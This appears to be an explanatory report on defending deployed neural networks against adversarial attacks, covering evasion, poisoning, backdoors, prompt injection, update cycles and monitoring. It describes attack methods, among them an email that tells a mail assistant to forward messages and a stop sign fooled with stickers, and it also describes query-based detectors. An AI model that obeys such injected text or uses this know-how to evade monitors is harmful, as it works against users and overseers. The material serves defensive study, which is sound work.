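# Updating deployed neural networks against adversarial attacks in medicine, defence and social services

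## What adversarial attacks on a deployed neural network are

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model err by manipulating its inputs, its training data or the model itself. Neural networks, the models behind most current image recognition, speech transcription and text generation, are vulnerable to such attacks even when they do very well on ordinary cases. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the early known instances to 1988, in work by the computer scientists Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when other researchers showed that altered messages could get past the simple models then used in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such alterations for neural networks, and a large research field has grown since.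 Hospitals, armed forces and welfare agencies that already run these models have to keep them working as new attacks appear.

### From input to decision

A neural network receives its input as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of 100 by 100 pixels, for instance, is a list of 10,000 brightness values. The network multiplies these values by numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over many layers. The last layer gives one score, or logit, for each possible answer. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, write the score of class k for input x as f_k(x). The decision ŷ is the class with the highest score:

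ŷ(x) = arg max over k of f_k(x)

Suppose a network for chest X-rays gives "pneumonia" a score of 2.1 and "no pneumonia" a score of 1.4. It outputs "pneumonia" because that score is higher. An attacker who wants the opposite answer only has to overcome the difference of 0.7. Language models work in much the same way, except that the classes are fragments of words and the model produces text one fragment at a time.

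Training sets the weights. The training algorithm takes examples with known answers and computes a loss, written L(y, f(x)), which is large when the scores favour something other than the correct answer y. It then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Once an organisation has deployed the model, the weights ordinarily stay the same until someone releases a new version, and so do the rules that turn a score into an action, such as the threshold above which a scan goes to a specialist. Unless the designers have built in some randomness, the same input gives the same scores every time on every copy of the model, so an altered input that works once will keep working on all copies until they are updated.

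### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection

NIST's taxonomy separates the training stage, in which the algorithm sets the weights, from the deployment stage, in which the finished model processes new data. In an evasion attack, which happens at the deployment stage, the attacker changes the model's input rather than the model itself. An input altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, the service recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool it with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

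In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants harmful examples in the data used to train a model or to retrain one already in use. In an early case, researchers wrote spam emails containing long runs of words that are common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on those emails associated the ordinary words with spam and began to block genuine messages.

A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. BadNets, the first published attack of this kind (2017), added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The resulting classifier assigned any image carrying the patch to that class. Backdoors are hard to notice in routine testing because test images rarely contain the trigger. They also require more of the attacker, who usually needs to influence the training data first and then get the trigger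 in front of the deployed model.

Prompt injection is specific to systems built on language models. Such a model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is supposed to work on in the same input, and nothing in the design reliably keeps the two apart. An attacker can therefore place text or images in the input that act as instructions. For example, a stranger can send an email that tells the assistant built into the recipient's mail program to forward other messages to an outside address, and the assistant may do so when it processes the inbox. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. In the direct form, the attacker is the user.

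### The arithmetic of an evasion attack

Researchers usually state an evasion attack as an optimisation problem. In the notation of Angioni and colleagues, the attacker looks for the altered input x′ that solves

maximise L(y, f(x′)) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y its correct answer, and ε (epsilon) the largest change allowed. The double bars stand for a measure of distance. One common choice is the largest change to any single number in the list, so with ε = 0.01 no pixel may change by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The attack succeeds if the decision for x′ differs from y. Finding x′ resembles training, except that the attacker changes the input instead of the weights and tries to raise the loss instead of lowering it. Both can use the same calculus to find whether to raise or lower each number.

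A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs in a single layer, shows why very small changes can be enough. Suppose the model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05. The attacker raises each input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each input with a negative weight by 0.01, so every shift increases the score. Each shift adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and together they add 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5.

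If the model converts its score to a probability with the standard logistic function, a shift of 5 can lower a case's score from 2.5 to −2.5, and its probability from about 92% to about 8%, even though no pixel changes by more than 1% of the brightness range. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.05, a hundredth as much, because the pixel changes would have random signs and their effects would mostly cancel.

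Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If each of n inputs changes by ε and the weights have average size m, the score can move by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. That change is much larger than the one in the example above, but it leaves the digits readable.

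They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since they behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) weakened this argument by measuring significant non-linear behaviour even within a small distance of an input, and more of it in the direction of an adversarial example than in a random direction. Vassilev and colleagues mention another explanation, that networks rely on image features that predict the right answer but do not match what people perceive. The linear example is best taken as a demonstration of how many small changes add up in an input with thousands of dimensions, rather than a full account of why deep networks fail.

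### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs the network's weights to compute the best direction in which to change each pixel, and not all attackers have them. NIST calls an attack *white-box* if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but evaluators assume full knowledge because a defence that survives a fully informed attacker should also survive less informed ones.

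In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's interior and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who receive the model's scores from those who receive only its final answer. Scores are more useful because a small rise or fall shows whether the last change to the input helped. Even without scores, recent methods can succeed against classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. In a *gray-box* attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights.

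An attacker can also work with almost no access to the target, by building or downloading a similar model, computing adversarial examples on it, and then trying them on the real system. This works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input altered to fool one model fools others too. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. A common explanation is that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes, so a change that moves an input across one model's boundary tends to move it across another's.

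How well an attack transfers depends on what the model it was developed on and the model it targets have in common. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of detectors for AI-generated pictures, using 240,000 altered images. Attacks tended to transfer better between detectors that shared a backbone (the large general-purpose network on which developers build a specialised one) or an architecture family, or that had similar pretraining or compatible training data. Tests that used a single source model, or averaged over several, could substantially understate how vulnerable a given detector was. This suggests that an organisation that builds its system on a freely available backbone gets only partial protection from keeping its own weights secret.

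*Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested 36 models hardened by adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it. Adversarial examples computed on the hardened models transferred to other models significantly better than examples computed on ordinary ones. A developer who updates a model this way and publishes it may therefore make other developers' models easier to attack.

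### Digital changes and physical objects

In the attacks described so far, the attacker can set every number in the input. This is realistic for someone who uploads a file, but someone who wants to fool a camera on a car or a drone can only change the physical objects that the camera records.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulties of attacking a classifier by altering a physical object such as a road sign. The camera's distance and angle keep changing, the attacker can't control the background, the camera can't detect very faint changes, and printers don't reproduce colours exactly. The researchers designed black and white stickers to work despite these difficulties and put them on a stop sign, where they looked like graffiti. The classifier identified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign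 in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. However, the researchers had trained the classifier themselves and had full access to it.

Commercial products have proved harder to attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, took published attacks that hide a traffic sign, computed them on public models and tried them on four car models from best-selling US brands. Two of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and car worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers. Part of the explanation seems to lie outside the neural network. Once these cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they have passed it, so an attack that hides the sign has to work whenever the camera might detect it. The same memory helps an attack that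 makes a false sign appear, since one mistaken detection is enough.

The low average should not reassure any particular manufacturer, because the attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain cars. The result shows that fooling a model is different from fooling the system around it, and that a success rate measured on the model alone can be very different from the rate against the whole product.

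Real attackers may not use optimisation at all. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, concluded in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) that the small pixel changes most common in the research literature are not a significant concern in practice. Most of the relevant attackers cannot make such changes, and they do not have to stay within a limit of ε. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

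### Measuring resistance

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker may alter each input within a stated limit, such as a given ε. The two can differ greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a type of network that got more than 99% of ordinary handwritten digits right but misclassified 89.4% of the digits they had altered.

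Robust accuracy is hard to measure because an input counts as robust only if *no* alteration within the limit changes the decision, and for a large network nobody can check every alteration. Testers can only run the attacks they have, so the figure they report is an upper bound, which falls whenever someone finds a better attack. For the same reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring each input against the attack that is most effective on it. Suppose three attacks each defeat a model on a different 10% of cases. Tested separately, each attack gives a robust accuracy of 90%, but an attacker who can choose among them for each case reduces it to 70%.

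The most informative test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. The same paper specifies that the attacker starts work after the defence is complete, and that any later change to the defence requires a new adaptive attack. Every update to a deployed model is such a change, so robustness figures for the old version do not apply to the new one.

Weak testing of defences has been a persistent problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. The designers of almost all of them believed they had tested with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks tailored to the defence, but often they had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adjusting it. The group bypassed all thirteen with well-known techniques. Five years later, Nasr and colleagues had similar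 results with language models. They bypassed twelve recent defences, most with a success rate above 90%, although the majority were originally reported to have rates near zero. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those that cryptographers can often give under stated assumptions. Confidence in a defence therefore rests mostly on how hard capable people have tried to break it.

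### What counts as a security update

A security update is any change to a deployed model, or to the system around it, made to resist an attack. Examples include retraining the network, adding an input filter that blocks suspicious files, withholding scores from users, limiting the number of queries from one account, and sending doubtful cases to a person. Updates made for other reasons, such as adopting a better architecture or responding to a change in the data, are not security updates, though they can still make a model easier or harder to attack.

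In medicine, a wrong output can leave a disease untreated or lead to treatment for a disease the patient does not have. In defence, an error can kill soldiers or civilians, and the attacker may be a state with the money and patience to study a system for years. Social-service models influence who receives money, housing or protection from abuse, and many of the people they affect have little means of contesting a mistake.

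## Why a model cannot be patched like ordinary software

Programmers who find a security bug in ordinary software can usually point to the code that causes it. For example, a program may copy a user's text into memory without checking its length, and adding a line of code that checks the length fixes the bug. The vendor sends out the corrected code as a patch, and customers can tell from the version number whether a machine still has the bug. In *Securing AI*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argue that machine-learning models rarely fit this process, because data, rather than a programmer's code, shapes how they behave.

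In the linear model with 10,000 inputs from the previous section, setting one weight to zero would only reduce the shift an attacker can cause from 5 to 4.9995. A noticeable improvement would require changing thousands of weights, which the model also uses to get ordinary cases right. Retraining makes such changes, but it can also alter the model's answers to cases unrelated to the attack, so developers repeat old tests on the new version (regression tests) before releasing it.

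Lohn and Hoffman name four ways a model's vulnerabilities differ from those in ordinary software. Patches are partial and costly, many systems stay vulnerable, a weakness can be specific to one user's model, and published attacks often fail outside the conditions in which researchers developed them. Their report dates from March 2022, before chatbots and AI agents came into wide use, so each claim needs checking against newer evidence.

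### Partial fixes and lasting weaknesses

Patching a model can make it less accurate and still leave it vulnerable. The winners of a competition to harden image classifiers against small changes to their inputs trained their model further on over a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and attacks using the same kinds of changes still succeeded more than half the time. The cost of retraining can also rule out a fix. OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3 but decided it was not serious enough to justify retraining the model, at an estimated $4.6 million.

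Fixes have improved since then, but they are still partial. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on speech-recognition models that organisations adapt from public ones. Averaged over three languages and four models, the attack raised the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words per 100 words spoken) from 16.4 to 92.6. Retraining with a method designed for this attack lowered the rate to 27.8, which is still about 70% more errors than the original models made on unaltered recordings.

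Defences against prompt injection have a similar record. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight published defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. It also argues that a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

Developers leave some known weaknesses in place. Besides cost and lost accuracy, one reason Lohn and Hoffman give is that protecting against one attack can increase vulnerability to another. For example, a defence against changes that hide a tank in an image may make it easier to get the model to detect a tank where there is none. Nafez and colleagues found a similar trade-off. An early version of their method protected well against attacks computed on the public model, but poorly against an attacker who knew the method and used it to train a similar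 model. Adding protection against that attacker weakened the defence against the simpler attack, and they could recover only part of the loss.

The clearest evidence of lasting vulnerability comes from language models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. Even at 0.5%, an attacker succeeds about once in 200 attempts, which is a small obstacle if each attempt takes no more effort than sending an email.

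However, the participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers therefore treat the figures as an upper bound for this type of attack rather than an estimate of how often it happens. Developers have since released newer models, but the underlying problem remains. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, calling it an "unresolved problem".

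### Weaknesses specific to one user's model

Many organisations adapt a general model to their own users or data. Lohn and Hoffman infer that a deceptive input might open one person's face-recognition lock but not another's, even if both locks started from the same base model. This would limit the damage from any one attack but would also make it harder to find out which users are vulnerable and to develop a patch that suits all of them.

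Recent experiments suggest that the shared base often matters more than the adaptation. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 image classifiers from 21 families of public backbones, using four datasets and four ways of adapting the backbone. Attacks computed on the backbone alone did better than strong methods that query the target, and came close to attacks with full access to it. In the speech experiments by Nafez and colleagues, attacks worked without any queries to the private model, even on models adapted with up to 1,000 hours of recordings.

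*SW-ProxyCE* (2026) draws the same conclusion for models that interpret electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Several private systems may use the same public encoder, the part that turns the raw recording into features, so a weakness in the encoder would put all of them at risk.

Attacks on language models can be more specific to one model. *CounterSteer* (2026) reports that only 7% of prompt injections that attackers had optimised against other models worked on a new target. The figure rose to 25% when the researchers removed two layers of protective instructions from the prompt, so part of the resistance came from the prompt rather than from differences between the models.

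It is safer to assume that an attack on a public base model also works on the models built from it until a test shows otherwise, and each adapted copy needs its own test.

### How brittle published attacks are

If published attacks are so brittle that they rarely work in practice, an organisation can wait for a proper fix. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher to hide it from an image-recognition system. The pattern fails if the system detects the launcher in even one frame.

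Later evidence mostly supports doubts about how well attacks on cameras work in practice. Wang and colleagues' attacks on commercial cars mostly failed. They also recalculated the success rates of earlier attacks to account for the way such cars keep detected signs in memory. The rates for some attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

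For prompt injection, an attacker needs only a place to put text, not a printed sticker or a favourable camera angle, and the text usually reaches the model as written. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested language models that operate a web browser. Injections that succeeded on GPT-5, the most robust model tested, also succeeded on other models 82.5% of the time on average. For injections that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, the figure was 39.1%. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against the hardest target available and expect it to work on easier ones.

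This result is compatible with the 7% in *CounterSteer* if a few attacks transfer well and most do not. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that most successful attacks in an earlier competition were specific to one model and task, while a significant subset worked on several with minimal changes. In *CounterSteer*, a single family of attacks accounted for at least 90% of the successes on two unrelated models. Most individual attacks on language models therefore work only narrowly, but attackers can choose the ones that transfer.

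Attackers also have to find attacks that work, which still takes skill. According to Nasr and colleagues, automated attacks on language models are slow and expensive, and human experts routinely do better by trial and error.

There is less evidence of actual harm, although criminal interest is growing. Google searched for prompt injections in an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month but excludes most social media. Most of those it found were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. The malicious ones were few and crude, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects them to become more common and more sophisticated.

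Later reports support this. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for this purpose.

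When an attack on a camera has been shown only in a laboratory, the operator can reasonably give it lower priority until someone reproduces it on the actual product. But an operator whose language model processes material from strangers is safer assuming that a published attack works.

### The update cycle

Responding to an attack takes eight steps: report or detection, reproduction, triage, temporary mitigation, permanent fix, checking, release, and confirmation at every site. Three kinds of organisation do this work. The model developer trains the network, the product maker builds it into a device or program, and the operator, such as a hospital or a welfare agency, uses the product to make decisions. One organisation may have more than one of these roles.

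The cycle begins when monitoring detects an attack or someone outside reports it. Outside reports often don't reach the right place. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and drew on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many researchers who found flaws did not know that reporting channels existed or which one applied. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

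Next, the developer has to reproduce the failure. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most reporting systems have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text field. A working example of the attack also matters more than it does for ordinary software, where a security team can often identify a vulnerable machine from its version number. Lohn and Hoffman therefore recommend that people who disclose a weakness in a model include one.

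Triage means deciding how urgent the problem is and who else has it. Organisations that receive a report do not normally pass it on, so a researcher who finds a flaw in many models may have to report it to each developer separately. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would tag reports and send them to subscribers. A company that uses a base model could subscribe to that model's tag and learn about a weakness without waiting for an attack on its own product.

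Temporary mitigations, such as an input filter or a second sensor, reduce the harm while the developer works on the model. Lohn and Hoffman want the people who disclose and handle vulnerabilities to prioritize these measures over patches, because a patch may never be available.

The permanent fix is usually to retrain the model or change the product's design. Testers then check that the new version resists the attack, including variants adapted to the fix, and that it still handles ordinary cases. After release, someone has to confirm that every site runs the new version. If all copies are identical, the vendor can publish a cryptographic hash, which is a digital fingerprint of the file, and each site can check its copy against it. If each site has adapted the model, the fingerprints differ, so each site has to run the known attack against its own system instead.

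| Step | Model developer | Product maker | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report or detection | Takes outside reports and attacks its own model | Compares failures across customers | Notices odd cases and their consequences |
| Reproduction | Reruns the exact model version | Reruns the whole product | Supplies the input, version and settings |
| Triage | Knows which other products use the model | Knows which customers use the affected feature | Knows what a wrong decision costs |
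| Temporary mitigation | Filters or limits access to a hosted model | Adds a filter or turns off a feature | Sends cases to staff or stops using the system |
| Permanent fix | Retrains the model | Redesigns the product, and retrains if it holds the weights | Changes the procedure around the decision |
| Checking | Tests the model against adaptive attacks | Tests the whole product | Tests on local cases |
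| Release | Publishes new weights or switches the hosted model | Ships the update | Installs it |
| Confirmation | Checks its own servers | Keeps track of installed versions | Runs the known attack on site |

These roles change when an organisation rents the model, sending its inputs to a supplier's servers and receiving only the outputs. The supplier can replace the model for all customers at once, which removes most of the delay at the end of the cycle. But the customer usually cannot inspect or retrain the weights, or keep using an old version after the supplier withdraws it. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the customer's earlier tests no longer apply. A contract can address some of these problems by requiring version numbers, advance notice of changes, a contact for urgent reports and a period in which the old and new versions are both available.

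Lohn and Hoffman predicted that responsibility for both mitigation and repair would shift from vendors to users. For rented models, the prediction seems right about mitigation, since the customer decides what the model may see and do. It is less accurate about repair, which only the supplier can do.

### Continual adaptive robustness

Robustness is usually defined over a single round, in which the defender releases a model, the attacker attacks it, and the defender loses if the attack succeeds. Dai, Xiang and colleagues objected in *Position* (2024) that this definition leaves out recovery, and proposed a goal they call continual adaptive robustness. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) defines it as follows:

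Let K(t) be the set of attacks the defender knows about at time t, and h_t the model in use at that time. The loss is

L(h_t, t) = average over all cases of [ max over attacks P in K(t) of ℓ(h_t(P(x)), y) ]

In words, the evaluator attacks each case x with whichever known attack does the most damage, and averages the resulting losses. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, L is the share of cases that the model gets wrong under attack. The definition sets two tolerated losses, with 0 < δ_known < δ_unknown, and a grace period Δt. At every time t, the model must satisfy

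L(h_t, t) ≤ δ_unknown, if the defender discovered any attack less than Δt ago

L(h_t, t) ≤ δ_known, otherwise

Suppose δ_known is 0.2, δ_unknown is 0.5 and Δt is 30 days, and a research group publishes a new attack on day 100. Until day 130, the model may get up to 50% of the attacked cases wrong. After that, it may get no more than 20% wrong, even if the attacker can choose the new attack or any old one. An update that stops the new attack but weakens the model against an old one can therefore fail the test. If another attack appears on day 120, the looser limit applies until day 150. When new attacks arrive more often than every 30 days, the stricter limit never applies.

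The 2024 version also limits the error on unaltered inputs at all times, which rules out fixes that make the model much worse for everyone.

A developer can defend a deployed model against new attacks in two simple ways, but both have serious drawbacks. One is to retrain the model from scratch on all known attacks whenever a new one appears, which is expensive and slow. The other is to train a model once to resist unforeseen attacks and leave it in place. According to Dai and colleagues, the best model of this kind in a benchmark of many attacks had a robust accuracy of only 3.3% against the worst of them. Continual robust training, which adjusts the existing model to each new attack, is a compromise between the two.

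The grace period is shorter than the exposure window because it begins when the defender discovers the attack, which the attacker may have known about for months. The definition also treats deployment as a single event, but a real update may take weeks to reach the last site.

### Counting the affected decisions

A simple calculation shows what a slow fix can cost. Suppose a system decides 400 cases a day, attackers manipulate 0.5% of them from the first day, and an effective fix is in place at every site after 60 days. If every manipulation succeeds, the number of affected decisions is

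400 × 0.005 × 60 = 120

A rough temporary measure can prevent more harm than a faster permanent fix. Suppose attackers affect 2 decisions a day and the permanent fix takes 60 days. If the operator adds a filter on day 5 that stops 80% of the manipulated cases, attackers affect 2 decisions a day for 5 days and 0.4 a day for the remaining 55, or 10 + 22 = 32 in total. Without the filter, they would affect 60 decisions even if the permanent fix took only 30 days.

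The total also rises if the attack is detected late or the fix is incomplete. If the attack had gone unnoticed for 90 days before the 60 days began, it would have affected another 180 decisions. If the permanent fix stops only three quarters of the attacks, the rest will still affect one decision every two days, or about 180 a year.

### Whether most systems need a robust model

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most organisations should not try to harden their models. Hardening can multiply the computation needed for training by 100 to more than 1,000, and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary cases. They ask how much accuracy an organisation should be willing to give up.

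Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost through hardening, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error caused by an attacker costs c_a. The model assumes that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while the hardened model gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than other inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, the expected cost per case is

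ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p

hardened model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z)

The two are equal when

z = c_a·p·A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = p·A. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. The competition winner described earlier lost 17 points from a starting accuracy of 79%, so attacks would have to make up about 22% of all inputs to justify that loss.

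Raff and colleagues argue that organisations can usually make attacks rarer or less useful by changing the system around the model. They can require registration before anyone submits an input, add hand-written rules, replace the model regularly so that a prepared attack goes out of date, and have experts audit a random sample of decisions. In one case, criminals defrauded a Chinese government tax office of $77 million by using stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition. Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, which doesn't require a better face-recognition model.

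They limit this advice to certain situations. In the eight cases they reviewed, hardening was most useful when a security breach had already exposed the model or its data, or when attackers could take apart a copy of the product, as with antivirus software. They also recommend it for high-risk models at governments and banks, and at companies whose models other companies build on.

Their own formula supports hardening when the errors an attacker causes are much more harmful than ordinary ones. If they are 100 times as harmful, the model with 95% accuracy could lose up to 48 percentage points and hardening would still be worthwhile, before training costs. For the competition winner, the share of attacks needed to justify hardening falls from 22% to about 0.27%. Even if half of the attacks still got through, it would be about 0.34%.

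The evidence on attackers with partial knowledge has also changed. Raff and colleagues cite a success rate of 33% or lower for such attackers, but Arakelyan and colleagues and Nafez and colleagues show that knowing the public base model can be nearly as effective as having full access. Some systems also leave little room for redesign. Drone operators can't require the objects a drone films to be registered, and a welfare office can't turn away applicants because their documents might be manipulated.

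The case against hardening is therefore convincing when the operator knows who submits the inputs, can check important decisions against another source, and can reverse mistakes with moderate effort. It is much weaker when strangers control the inputs, nobody can check the result in time, and a single successful attack does serious harm.

No developer has yet shown that a language model can reliably resist prompt injection, so operators have to restrict what a language-model agent can do, however well the developer has hardened the model. For example, they can require a person's approval before the agent sends money or deletes files.

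## Monitoring a model in use for signs of attack

The update cycle can't begin until someone notices an attack. Monitoring a deployed model means comparing its inputs and outputs with what is normal for that model and alerting someone to any differences. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe the methods for this as still immature in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers.

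### What to record

An operator who wants to recognise an attack and reproduce it later needs a record of each decision. The record should contain the exact input, the model's scores and final answer, the version of the model, the time, and the user or device that sent the input. The operator should add the true outcome when it becomes known. The exact input matters because a compressed copy of an image may lose the small changes that fooled the model. Without the version number, a developer may test the attack on a model that never had the weakness.

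A system with several components needs a fuller record. For a language-model agent, the record should include the documents it retrieved and the actions it took, because a prompt injection may be in any of them. Rao and colleagues found that logs from such systems are often scattered across machines and hard to combine, so every component should attach the same case number to its entries. Research has concentrated on detecting and preventing attacks that rely on repeated queries. *SEA* (2023) describes logging, analysing and sharing the full evidence of an attack as under-explored.

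Privacy limits what an operator can keep. Inputs may be medical scans or benefit applications, and even a log without names can identify people through the times and details of their activity. The law may forbid sharing personal data without consent, and customer contracts may prevent a supplier from passing logs on. To protect secrets, military and other closed systems may have no connection to outside networks, in which case the vendor can't see an attack at one site and warn the others.

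One compromise is to delete raw inputs after a short time, keep compact fingerprints of them for longer, and preserve the full record whenever an alarm occurs. A fingerprint can show that two inputs were similar, but the operator can't use it to reproduce an attack. If the operator deletes inputs after 30 days and discovers the attack after 90, they will no longer have the earliest examples.

### Unusual inputs

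The simplest signal is an input unlike those the model normally receives. To detect such inputs, the operator runs a large set of ordinary inputs through a neural network and records the features it computes for each one. The monitoring software calculates the centre and spread of these features, then measures how far each new input's features lie from the centre. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, such as the distance within which 99% of ordinary inputs fall. Some of the input filters in the next section use similar scores to block individual inputs.

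Unusual inputs are often harmless. A new camera or document template can produce many in a day. Attackers' inputs can also look ordinary, especially in model extraction, where the attacker sends many queries and trains a substitute model on the answers. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, point out that the individual queries often come from ordinary text or standard questions. They therefore looked for changes in the traffic as a whole.

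### Shifts in outputs, errors and traffic

Many changes that are too small to matter individually can add up to a noticeable shift in a model's answers. To detect one, an operator records how often the model gives each answer during a normal period, compares those rates with the rates in each new batch of cases, and raises an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would explain. The same method works for error rates if someone checks the answers.

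Suppose a model normally flags 8% of cases for investigation. In a batch of 1,500, it should flag about 120, with a standard deviation of √(1,500 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 10.5. An alarm set at three standard deviations below the expected count requires a drop of about 32 flags. If attackers manipulate 0.5% of cases and each manipulation removes one flag, the average drop is only 7.5 flags.

A larger batch helps because the effect of the attack grows in proportion to the number of cases, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The expected drop reaches three standard deviations at about 26,500 cases. A system that decides 400 cases a day would need about 66 days to collect them. This is longer than the 60-day repair in the previous section's example, so counting outputs is a poor way to catch a small attack on a small system.

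Liu and colleagues compared the inputs themselves, in batches of 1,500 queries to a language model. Their detector converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the new batch with batches of normal queries, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within the normal batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two batches)

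If both batches contain the same mixture of queries, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the new batch has different content, the average similarity between the batches falls and the result rises. The researchers set the alarm threshold by comparing normal batches with one another, so they needed no examples of attacks.

The detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal batches. It caught every batch in which an attacker sent at least a quarter of the queries, 93.7% of batches when the attacker sent 10%, and 59% when the attacker sent 5%. Its sensitivity therefore falls quickly when an attacker's queries are mixed with those of many ordinary users. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also warns that methods based on query patterns may fail against attackers who imitate normal use.

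Ordinary changes in the population or the equipment also shift the traffic, so operators have to update the baseline from time to time. An attack that grows slowly enough can become part of the new baseline.

### Runs of similar queries

A black-box attacker usually has to try many versions of the same input. *Blacklight* (2020) explains that this search produces a series of similar images, because the final adversarial example must stay close to the original. Stateful detectors store earlier queries and look for such a series.

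Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, describe a detector for images that works as follows:

1. A neural network turns each new image into a fingerprint of 512 numbers. The researchers trained it to give nearly the same fingerprint to altered copies of one picture.
2. The detector compares the fingerprint with the stored fingerprints of earlier queries. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.
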